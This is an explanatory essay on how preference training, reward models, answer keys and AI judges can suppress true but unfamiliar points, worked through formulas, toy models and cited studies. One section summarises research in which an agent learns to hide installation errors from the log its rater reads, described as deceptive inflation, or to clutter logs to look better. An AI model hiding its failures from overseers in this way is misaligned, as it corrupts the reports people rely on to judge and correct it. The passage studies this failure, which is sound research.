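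None of the studies cited here gives raters both answers that omit a relevant point and answers that contain a correct point they don't recognise. Anyone who runs that experiment will have to allow for the instability of raters' scores. Suppose raters deduct an average of 6 points out of 100 for a correct but unfamiliar point, and the difference between each person's ratings of the two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers would need about 140 people to rate both versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty. They would need considerably more to show whether it was larger or smaller than the penalty for an omission.

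## How rating errors become training reward

A penalty of a few points is hard to detect in people's ratings, but it can have a large effect on a model trained on them. We can see how from two standard formulas, one that converts people's choices into a reward and one that predicts how a model will behave after training on that reward.

### From choices to a reward

Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that a rater's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the two scores:

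P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Here exp is the exponential function. A wins half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if it is one point ahead, and 88% if it is two points ahead. Developers find the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, and the reward model learns to predict those scores. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question would change nothing.

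### From the reward to the model's behaviour

Training then looks for a model that earns a high average reward without drifting too far from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this stage. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence measures how different the two models' answers are, and β sets how much each unit of difference costs. With a small β, drifting is cheap. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem:

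trained probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The solution follows because the quantity above equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the distribution on the right. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the quantity is largest when the model matches that distribution exactly.

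Rafailov and colleagues used this result to design direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO aims at the same solution, so skipping the reward model does not remove a bias in the comparisons.

Together, the two formulas imply that training can strongly amplify a preference. The gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If raters favour an answer by 60 to 40, their odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, so the trained model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other are about 58 times the reference model's. This calculation assumes that training works perfectly and runs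 to completion, but developers may stop well before then.

### A toy model of the tick answer

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how the formulas treat something raters don't recognise.

Suppose a rater gives one point for each consideration they accept as sound and takes off two for anything they think is an error. They have never heard of the red-meat allergy. If an answer mentions it, they judge it an error with probability e and otherwise award the point. If an answer omits it, they don't notice, so the score stays the same.

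The average reward for mentioning the allergy is (1 − e) × 1 − e × 2, or 1 − 3e. Mentioning it increases the reward only if e is below one third. Even if raters accepted the allergy 60% of the time, training would still push the model to leave it out.

Now suppose the reference model mentioned the allergy in 20% of its answers:

| Chance that a rater takes the allergy for an error (e) | Average reward for mentioning it | Comparisons won against the same answer without it | Trained answers that mention it, β = 1 | Trained answers that mention it, β = 0.1 |
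|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 60% | 27% | 93% |
| 33% | 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 45% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 38% | 13% | 0.2% |

In the bottom row, the answer that mentions the allergy still wins 38% of its comparisons, but training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of mentioning it by exp(−5), or about 0.007. The reference model's odds of 1 to 4 become about 1 to 594, so the trained model almost never mentions the allergy.

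If raters can't tell true unfamiliar claims from false ones, e is the same for both, so at e = 20% the model would also learn to mention an invented allergy 93% of the time. Asking raters to be less suspicious would therefore preserve both true and false claims. Linking to a source, as suggested earlier, might mostly help the true ones.

Some knowledgeable raters would also help. Suppose one in five raters know about the allergy, as in the survey of US clinicians, and they always reward mentioning it and take off a point for omitting it. Mentioning the allergy then increases the expected reward as long as the other raters mistake it for an error less than half the time, rather than less than a third.

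As a shortcut, the toy model averages the raters' scores before predicting their choices, but in reality each rater either accepts the allergy or doubts it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who accept it choose the answer that mentions it 73% of the time, and raters who doubt it choose that answer 12% of the time. If raters are evenly split, the answer wins 43% of comparisons instead of 38%, and mention of the allergy falls to about 1% of answers after training instead of 0.2%. The break-even share of doubters rises from 33% to 38%.

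The difference arises because a comparison records which answer a rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a related result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When annotators judge by different criteria, pooling their choices amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking does not recover a scale of value that all the annotators share.

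### Claims that come with better answers

In the toy model, the two answers differ only in whether they mention the allergy. But a model that mentions a rare allergy may also tend to write more thorough answers, which raters may like.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of link for answers that agree with the user. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends on how it correlates with the learned reward among the reference model's own answers. With a small amount of training, it becomes more common if answers with the behaviour get a higher average reward than answers without it.

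Suppose an answer gains 0.8 points for being thorough and loses 0.5 for mentioning the allergy. The reference model writes thorough answers that mention the allergy 20% of the time, thorough answers that omit it 10% of the time, and brief answers that omit it the other 70%. Answers that mention the allergy average 0.3 points and the rest average 0.1, so light training (β = 1) raises the share that mention it from 20% to 23%. Heavier training (β = 0.1) cuts that share to about 1%, because thorough answers that omit the allergy score highest and become nearly all of the model's output.

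These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that a lightly trained model could still mention unfamiliar considerations when a developer checks it, then stop mentioning them after further training.

### A preference for typical text

Raters in the toy model react to a particular claim. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general tendency called *typicality bias*, in which annotators prefer text that resembles what they usually read. As a stand-in for how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigns to it. Leaving aside a noise term that is the same for every answer to a question, they write the reward as

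reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

If α is above zero, annotators reward typical text even when its quality is no better.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured predictability with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than an answer one standard deviation less predictable than its rival. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

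Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model gives three factors:

reference probability × exp(α × log(reference probability) / β) × exp(true quality / β)

The middle factor is the reference probability raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

trained probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When α is positive, the exponent is above 1, which exaggerates the differences between probabilities. Suppose a reference model tells one joke three times as often as another that is just as good. With an exponent of 2, the trained model tells the first joke nine times as often as the second. In the extreme, the model tells the same joke every time, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

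*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α as 0.57 from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the whole log-probability is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes about 3.2 to 1. Using 0.57 without this adjustment would give an exponent of 6.7 and a ratio of about 1,570 to 1. The derivation still shows the direction of the bias, but the estimate doesn't support an exponent as large as 6.7.

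### Typical wording and familiar reasons

The estimate is also weak evidence of how annotators treat unfamiliar considerations. Predictability mostly reflects wording, and a plainly worded claim can still be unfamiliar. A base model's training data also includes far more medicine than most raters have read, so the allergy may be quite predictable to the model in an answer about ticks but seem absurd to a rater.

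Matching pairs by correctness removes many of the most relevant cases. A rater who thought the allergy was an error would probably give that answer a lower correctness rating, so the pair would not qualify. In most of the remaining pairs, the raters had no such objection.

Some of the preference for typical text may be justified. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or more relevant, and clear writing is often predictable. The regression on the matched pairs did not control for clarity or length, so either could account for part of α.

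*Verbalized Sampling* reports a second test, in which five base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. That test did not match the answers for quality at all, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people. The result fits typicality bias, but also the simpler explanation that better answers tend to be easier to predict.

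### When raters see only part of what happened

A different problem, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, is that raters often see only part of an AI system's work. In their model, a rater forms a belief about what probably happened from the available evidence and prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it rewards the system for how good its work looks, which can differ from how good it is.

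In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a rater reads. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A trusting rater assumes the agent skipped it, which is less bad than failing, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which clutters the log. A sceptical rater takes the missing message to mean that the agent skipped the package, so training teaches the agent to turn on detailed logging.

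Lang and colleagues call the first result *deceptive inflation*, because the agent makes the rater overestimate it. They call the second *overjustification*, because the agent does worse work to avoid being underestimated. They prove that training on such ratings leads to at least one of the two if the evidence follows predictably from what the agent did and the best-looking behaviour is not the best behaviour.

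Both examples depend on what the rater assumes about things the log doesn't mention. Someone who reads a confident list of tick precautions and assumes it covers the important ones is like the trusting rater. The model earns no extra reward for adding what is missing, because the rater already gives it credit for completeness.

The red-meat allergy example fits the theory less neatly, because the rater can see every word of the answer but not whether the claim is true. Suppose we count the claim's truth as the hidden part, and the line is really worth 1 point but raters value it at −0.5. A model that drops the line then gives up real value and removes the raters' underestimate. This meets the formal definition of overjustification, even though the model has justified nothing. Adding a link to a medical review would be closer to the ordinary meaning of the word and would keep the information.

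If developers knew what raters believed, they could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four cases where standard training went wrong. The correction found the best behaviour in three cases, though in one of them only by luck. It failed in the fourth because two outcomes looked identical to the rater, so no number of comparisons could show which one the rater would really prefer.

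*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further. It describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a robot hand and gave it good feedback because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about the mistake could treat the feedback as approval of grasping. In the same way, they could read a low mark for the allergy as reasonable disapproval of invented claims, rather than as evidence about the allergy. But they would have to know why the rater objected, which comparisons don't record.

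Raters' beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people to think differently about an AI agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Telling annotators that a model is reliable on medicine might therefore lower e for both true and false claims.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback in hindsight, because people are less uncertain about outcomes they have already experienced. Someone who got hives after eating steak would value the line about the allergy far more than a rater who judged it right after reading it. But most people bitten by a tick never develop the allergy, and in hindsight they might call the same line irrelevant. Hindsight feedback would help with rare risks only if it included enough of the people affected, or gave their experience enough weight.

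### Preference collapse

Training can distort preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that the KL penalty passes the reference model's biases on to the trained model.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer with the allergy, but the reference model gives that answer only 20% of the time and the version without it the other 80%. With β = 1, the trained model's share for the allergy answer is

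(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

Although 60% of raters wanted the answer to mention the allergy, most trained answers would still omit it. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the reference model's influence but also exaggerates the majority's preference, so 94% of answers would mention the allergy.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, the trained model may ignore that answer no matter how many raters prefer it. When they sampled pairs of answers from two small models, one answer was often vastly more probable than the other. They suspect this is partly due to length, since each extra token makes a text less probable. The finding is hard to apply to a consideration because it concerns the probability of exact texts, and a model can express a consideration in thousands of ways. A model may have a 20%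 chance of mentioning the allergy in some form even if a particular sentence about it is extremely improbable.

The KL penalty keeps a model near the reference model, which preserves the reference model's omissions as well as its variety. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual account of the penalty, that it helps to preserve variety and prevent collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. Without any penalty, a perfectly trained model would choose the majority's answer every time, even if the reward model reflected a preference of only 51% to 49%.

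For answers that resemble natural language, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, designed to make a model give answers in proportion to people's preferences. In tests on the two small models, the bonus reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. In the toy example where half of raters' reactions were negative, a model that matched preferences exactly would mention the allergy in 38% of answers instead of 0.2%. It would mention an equally doubtful false claim just as often.

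### How much training narrows a model's answers

The theory predicts that training on preferences will narrow what a model says. Measurements show that models' output does narrow after pre-training, but human raters may not be the main cause.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. They gave each copy prompts from 15 tasks, collected 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the three versions start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

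| Version of Olmo 3 | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference training (DPO) | Change in reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before training on comparisons began. Karouzos and colleagues think this happened because its example answers came from only two other AI models. Human annotators also contributed little to the comparisons used in the next stage. Most came from a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and for the Instruct version a GPT model judged some of the others. Human preferences may still have had an indirect influence if they shaped the models that supplied the examples.

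Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. The base model answered 56% of one set of maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 93% for the Think version, and a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on an instruction-following test, about 60% in mathematics and under 10% on one of the coding tests.

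Narrowing does more harm when the most common answer is wrong. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, taking the majority vote of a model's 16 answers gave worse results than using a single answer, because the model kept repeating the misconception. Narrowing could similarly favor bad advice such as using petroleum jelly to remove ticks.

Other studies disagree about which training stage matters most. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories, then measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated base model. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% in the other, with no further drop at DPO. Although the models wrote more predictably, their preference for predictable stories did not detectably increase when they judged stories by others.

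*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that points to preference training instead, because supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of questions on a truthfulness test each produced answers that all meant the same thing. Skobelev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RLHF made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of its responses to instructions.

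Narrowing isn't inevitable, either. Skobelev and colleagues compared four models with people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the models. On programming problems, some models were too uniform, and others were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level of variety in both cases. This fixes narrowing caused by too little data, but collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove a bias that annotators share.

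Models can also retain information that they rarely include in their answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. Zhang and colleagues use this gap between what models describe and what they do by asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. Someone with a tick bite could similarly ask for five possible consequences and how likely each is. That might bring up the allergy, but only for people who think to ask.

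None of these measurements shows whether models lose true considerations that few raters know about. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect that answers have become more alike, but not which perspectives have disappeared. A model could give 16 very different answers about tick bites that all omit the allergy, or 16 nearly identical ones that all mention it. Counting how many answers mention the allergy after each stage of Olmo 3's training would test this more directly.

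## Step labels, answer keys and AI judges

Developers can replace a single overall mark with smaller questions, such as whether each step of a solution is sound, whether an answer is on a list of acceptable ones, or whether a program passes a set of tests. These checks record some errors much more readily than others, and an error that isn't recorded cannot affect the reward.

### A missing step has no label

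A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers train it on solutions with a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large collection of such labels for mathematics, in 2023. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training data typically uses three labels (correct, neutral and incorrect), and that the neutral label often goes to redundant steps. A labeller can therefore mark a redundant step but not a missing one.

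Suppose a model solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x, without checking whether x could be zero. It concludes that x = 3 and misses the other answer, x = 0. A labeller who notices the mistake can mark the division as incorrect, but one who misses it will mark both steps correct, and the model will learn that the solution was complete.

To measure how well models detect such gaps, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular errors, including missing conditions. Only written steps can be labeled, so when a condition is missing, the labels mark the steps that go wrong without it, an average of 2.5 per solution. They then tested 25 models and three human volunteers, using a score on which random guessing gets 50.

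| Flaw in the solution | Human volunteers | Open models trained to score steps | Proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 61.5 | 72.4 |
| A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| A missing condition | 81.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| A redundant step | 80.2 | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| No flaw (a different correct solution) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.3 |

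The models trained to score steps did little better than guessing on missing conditions, and both groups of models did better on false statements. The volunteers' scores varied much less, but they judged only 50 solutions of each kind. Each volunteer also judged different kinds, so a small difference between two rows may reflect who judged them.

The models trained to score steps did worst on redundant steps, which they mostly failed to flag. They don't seem to penalise extra content in general.

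The bottom row is only weak evidence that these models treat unexpected but correct methods fairly. None of the 165 alternative solutions had errors, so a model that approved every step would get a perfect score on them, and some of these models approve nearly everything. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps across the benchmark but caught only 21.2% of flawed ones. Another language model wrote the alternative solutions, and their methods may have been quite ordinary.

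Developers could easily overlook a weakness like this if they only check final answers. Math-Shepherd, a step-scoring model, scored 47.0 overall on the benchmark, worse than guessing, while a Qwen model of similar size scored 65.5. Yet when each model picked the best of eight solutions to a problem, Math-Shepherd chose one with the right final answer slightly more often (74.3% against 73.4%).

### Answers that the key leaves out

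Suppose an answer key for the tick question lists tweezers, cleaning, and watching for a rash or fever. The line about red meat gets no marks, because whoever wrote the key didn't think of it. If the grader also deducts marks for anything not on the key, the line lowers the score.

These two rules have different effects in training. In the earlier toy model, a consideration that received exactly zero reward stayed as common as it was in the reference model, while one that received a small penalty almost disappeared. But if the reward also favours short answers, a consideration with zero reward can in effect be penalised for its length.

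Language models now write many answer keys, and Chen and colleagues tested how well they do it. They gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Sometimes the model listed every word that fitted the rule, as it would when writing an answer key, and sometimes it judged one word at a time. They scored the models with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of fitting words the model found with the share of its chosen words that fitted. A perfect score is 1.

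Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the score for listing rose with model size from 0.26 to 0.48, and the score for judging rose from 0.60 to 0.77. All the words were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall any. They also understood the rule. When the three smaller models had to write it as a short program, they scored at least 0.98.

Letting a model reason before it answers can close the gap. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost the same as its score for judging. A reasoning model can go through the 15 words one by one, but nobody has a ready-made list of everything that might matter after a tick bite.

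Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading open-ended answers, seem to have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cite research which found that models wrote much worse rubrics than people did, and that the models were weak at choosing the criteria rather than applying them.

### Reviewing a key

The earlier finding that models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones comes from answer keys that list words with a given meaning. The researchers took 240 keys from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They added two wrong words to one copy of each key, deleted two right words from another, and asked models to correct each copy. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, caught 71% of the wrong words and restored 10% of the missing ones. A 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 15%.

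The largest, with 72 billion parameters, restored 38% of the missing words, but mostly by adding more words to everything. It added an average of 5.5 unlisted words to keys with nothing missing, compared with about 1.1 for the smaller models. (Some of these may have been genuine synonyms that WordNet lacks.)

The six-to-seven ratio doesn't allow for such false alarms. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1, they also recorded how often it changed a key that was already perfect:

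| | Wrong entries, word lists | Missing entries, word lists | Wrong entries, word meanings | Missing entries, word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that GPT-5.1 corrected | 94% | 64% | 86% | 57% |
| Perfect keys where it made the same kind of change | 64% | 54% | 65% | 84% |
| Difference, in points | 30 | 9 | 20 | −27 |

In the top row, GPT-5.1 appears fairly good at both tasks. With false alarms subtracted, it still detected wrong entries, but its 9-point advantage on missing entries in the word lists could be due to chance. With word meanings, it was more likely to add something to a complete key than to restore a missing word.

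GPT-5.1 proposed removing something from about two thirds of the perfect answer keys, even when a simple spelling rule determined which words belonged. The words were ordinary, so unfamiliarity probably wasn't the reason. But an AI reviewer that proposes removing correct answers this often could easily do the same to an unusual one.

Chen and colleagues argue that repeated review makes an answer key too narrow, because each round removes wrong entries but doesn't restore missing ones. If reviewers also remove correct answers, the key gets worse with each round.

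A school assessment system whose answer keys went through this kind of review showed a similar pattern. Among the answer-key errors behind failed questions, 316 were missing answers and 33 were wrong answers. These counts support the direction of the effect but not its size, because the evaluator that classified the errors was unreliable. When it regraded the same open questions, it repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts.

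### Tests that reject correct programs

A test suite is like an answer key for programs. It runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with those the suite's author expected. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites from the descriptions of 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct programs and 904 incorrect ones. The suites written by the four Qwen2.5 models rejected 94% to 98% of the incorrect programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones.

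When the tests rejected correct solutions, the cause was usually an error in the tests rather than an unforeseen approach in the solution. Of the 164 suites examined from the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but rejected even the standard reference solution, usually because the model had miscalculated an expected output. Some required an error message for inputs that the description never mentioned. Suites that accepted the reference solution wrongly rejected no more than about 5% of the other correct programs.

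A smaller result fits the worry about unforeseen solutions better. The correct programs all came from Qwen models, so tests written by a Qwen model might be suited to similar code. The researchers collected another 1,781 correct programs from three other model families. Among the 14-billion-parameter model's suites that accepted the reference solution, the rate of wrong rejections rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. Since the new programs were also correct, the suites must have depended on incidental features of Qwen-written code. A test suite can therefore reject correct work for being different, even if no one has read the work and found it strange.

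Two remedies worked fairly well. Discarding every test suite that rejected a known correct program cut wrong rejections to about 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites, depending on the model that wrote them. Many of the discarded suites became usable when their wrong expected outputs were replaced with the known correct program's actual outputs. This raised the usable share of the 14-billion-parameter model's suites from 21% to 69%.

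Both remedies require a correct solution to start from, which developers don't have for problems that nobody has solved.

Reasoning helped less reliably here than with word lists. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's test suites from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1's suites, the share fell from 39% to 32%, which could be due to chance.

### Training on an incomplete key

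Developers can use an answer key in reinforcement learning by rewarding a model only for answers that appear on it. To measure the harm from using a model-written key, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a small model with such a key and another with a reference key, keeping the rest of the training identical.

In one version, the model had to name a number that met a condition, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written key contained 93% of the right answers. The small model answered 88.8% of questions correctly before training, 95.3% after training on this key and 97.2% after training on the complete one. Training on the complete key gave higher accuracy in all six pairs of runs.

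In the other version, the model had to name a word with a given meaning, and the model-written key contained only 51% of the words in WordNet. The copy trained with this key reached 72.6% accuracy, and the copy trained with WordNet's own list reached 91.1%. This 18.5-point gap overstates the harm, because the researchers also used WordNet to score the answers. Correct words missing from WordNet counted as wrong, and the second copy was scored against the same list it had trained on.

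Training didn't suppress correct answers missing from the key, though the researchers had expected it to. In the word task, these made up 11.2% of the model's correct answers before training and 12.1% after training on the incomplete key. After training on WordNet's list, which rewarded them, they rose to 15.6%. The incomplete key seems to have limited their growth rather than eliminated them. But the training was short, and in the earlier example of thorough answers, light training left the allergy in place while heavier training removed it.

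Much of the harm came from errors in the key. For the copy trained on the model-written key, 17.9% of the answers that key rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard, compared with 4.1% for the other copy. Developers of a real system would miss this because they would measure progress with the same flawed key.

### Finding what is gone when the original is there

Developers also have AI models judge answers without a key. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a basic skill such a judge needs. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could solve this perfectly by comparing the two texts.

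The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100. It scored 87 on poems and 95 on number sequences, but only 31 on changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code.

The inserted lines were out of place but not false, which makes this a rare comparison between omissions and unexpected content. We can still learn little from it about the meat allergy, because a sentence about red meat looks much like other medical advice, while the style of a line about Hogwarts makes it obvious in a poem. The models also only had to find the inserted lines, not decide whether they deserved a lower mark.

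Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism, which links each part of a text to other parts. A deleted line leaves nothing to link to. When they put a "missing line" marker at every gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed where the gaps were, which would help any reader.

These models are from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can detect a missing reason or warning, because a judge rarely has a complete answer to compare with the one it is grading.

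### Judging a note without a complete copy

Fox and colleagues tested judges under more realistic conditions. The judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note, then decides whether the note is sound. The researchers built their own notes so that they knew exactly what was missing.

The researchers first had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. On consultations they had written themselves, the model found 646 of the 650 facts they had put in. They then corrected each note until it matched the list, and made copies that each had a single flaw. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes.

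The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices:

- whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether it answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether it judged the note once or eight times

Each judge scored both the flawed note and the complete version. The researchers measured how often the flawed note got the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across the eight designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

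In practice, a judge has only one note, with no complete version to compare it with. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference too small to be useful.

These judges had to answer without reasoning first. On a smaller set of notes, giving one of them a large reasoning budget raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two scores did not close. The choice of model matters as well as the design. With a Gemini model as the judge, two of the designs scored about 0.95 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The design that scored 0.68 flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and under 4% of complete notes.

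The transcript supported none of the statements the researchers added to the notes, so we don't learn how the judges would treat a true statement they had never seen before.

### Asking for completeness

Telling a judge to look for omissions mostly makes it object more often, which can lead it to reject sound work. Fox and colleagues showed this with MEDEC, the collection of clinical texts mentioned earlier, in which the only planted errors are false statements. When they told the judge that a text also had to be complete, it flagged 97% of the flawed texts, up from 88%, but it also flagged 73% of the error-free texts, up from 53%.

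Other changes of wording had little effect. One judge that the researchers already used in production had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it left the score on omissions at about 0.5, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 0.56. An automated search for better prompts also produced no improvement that held up on new notes.

Taking eight judgements instead of one raised the score on omissions by only 0.036 on average, probably because the judge tended to make the same mistake each time.

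### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing.

They tested two versions. In the first, one model call listed the facts without seeing the note, another removed weak entries and graded the rest by importance, and a third checked whether each fact was in the note. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. The second version put the whole procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason. It cost about a tenth as much per note.

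| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10, averaged over eight judgements | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, combined over eight judgements | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List every fact, flag a note that lacks any | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| List and grade facts, flag a note that lacks a critical one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

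The third row shows why importance matters. That method listed about 62 facts per consultation, and even a good note leaves some of them out. Similarly, every answer would fail a rubric that required every conceivable point about ticks.

Averaging obscured most of what the checks had found. A typical list had about 38 facts, so omitting one barely changed a note's coverage. On a smaller set of notes, the researchers compared two ways of using the same checks, each of which wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes. Flagging notes with low average coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

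Giving the judge a list of facts helped, but judging each fact separately helped more. On that smaller set, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Putting the list in its prompt, but still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.63. Making a separate decision about each fact raised it to 0.79. If human raters are similar, a checklist will help them more when they have to answer every item than when they only read it before giving a mark.

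The researchers built the test by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a judge that works the same way. They point out that a much cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts, did about as well at ranking the flawed note below its twin. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the list-based system and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the list-based system every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

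The methods also needed adjusting for real notes. Among notes from commercial AI scribes in which a separate review had found no problems, the first version flagged 22% and the second flagged 44%. Some of these flags may have been right, because the review could have missed problems. After the researchers reset the second version's threshold, it flagged 32% of notes with a known omission and 5% of the others.

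### What a list can't find

A check against a list misses anything that isn't on the list. The staged system scored 0.66 on added or altered content, well below the ordinary judges, because an invented fact doesn't reduce the number of listed facts that a note contains. Developers who use such a check therefore need a second judge to detect false statements.

Suppose they grade the tick answers this way, using the three standard points as the checklist. The standard answer, the one with the allergy and the one with petroleum jelly all get full marks. The second judge then has to reject the petroleum jelly but not the allergy, without help from the checklist.

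An AI model may be better suited to that job than most human raters, because its training data probably covers the allergy. The model would then mainly risk marking down ideas that are rare in that data or missing from it.

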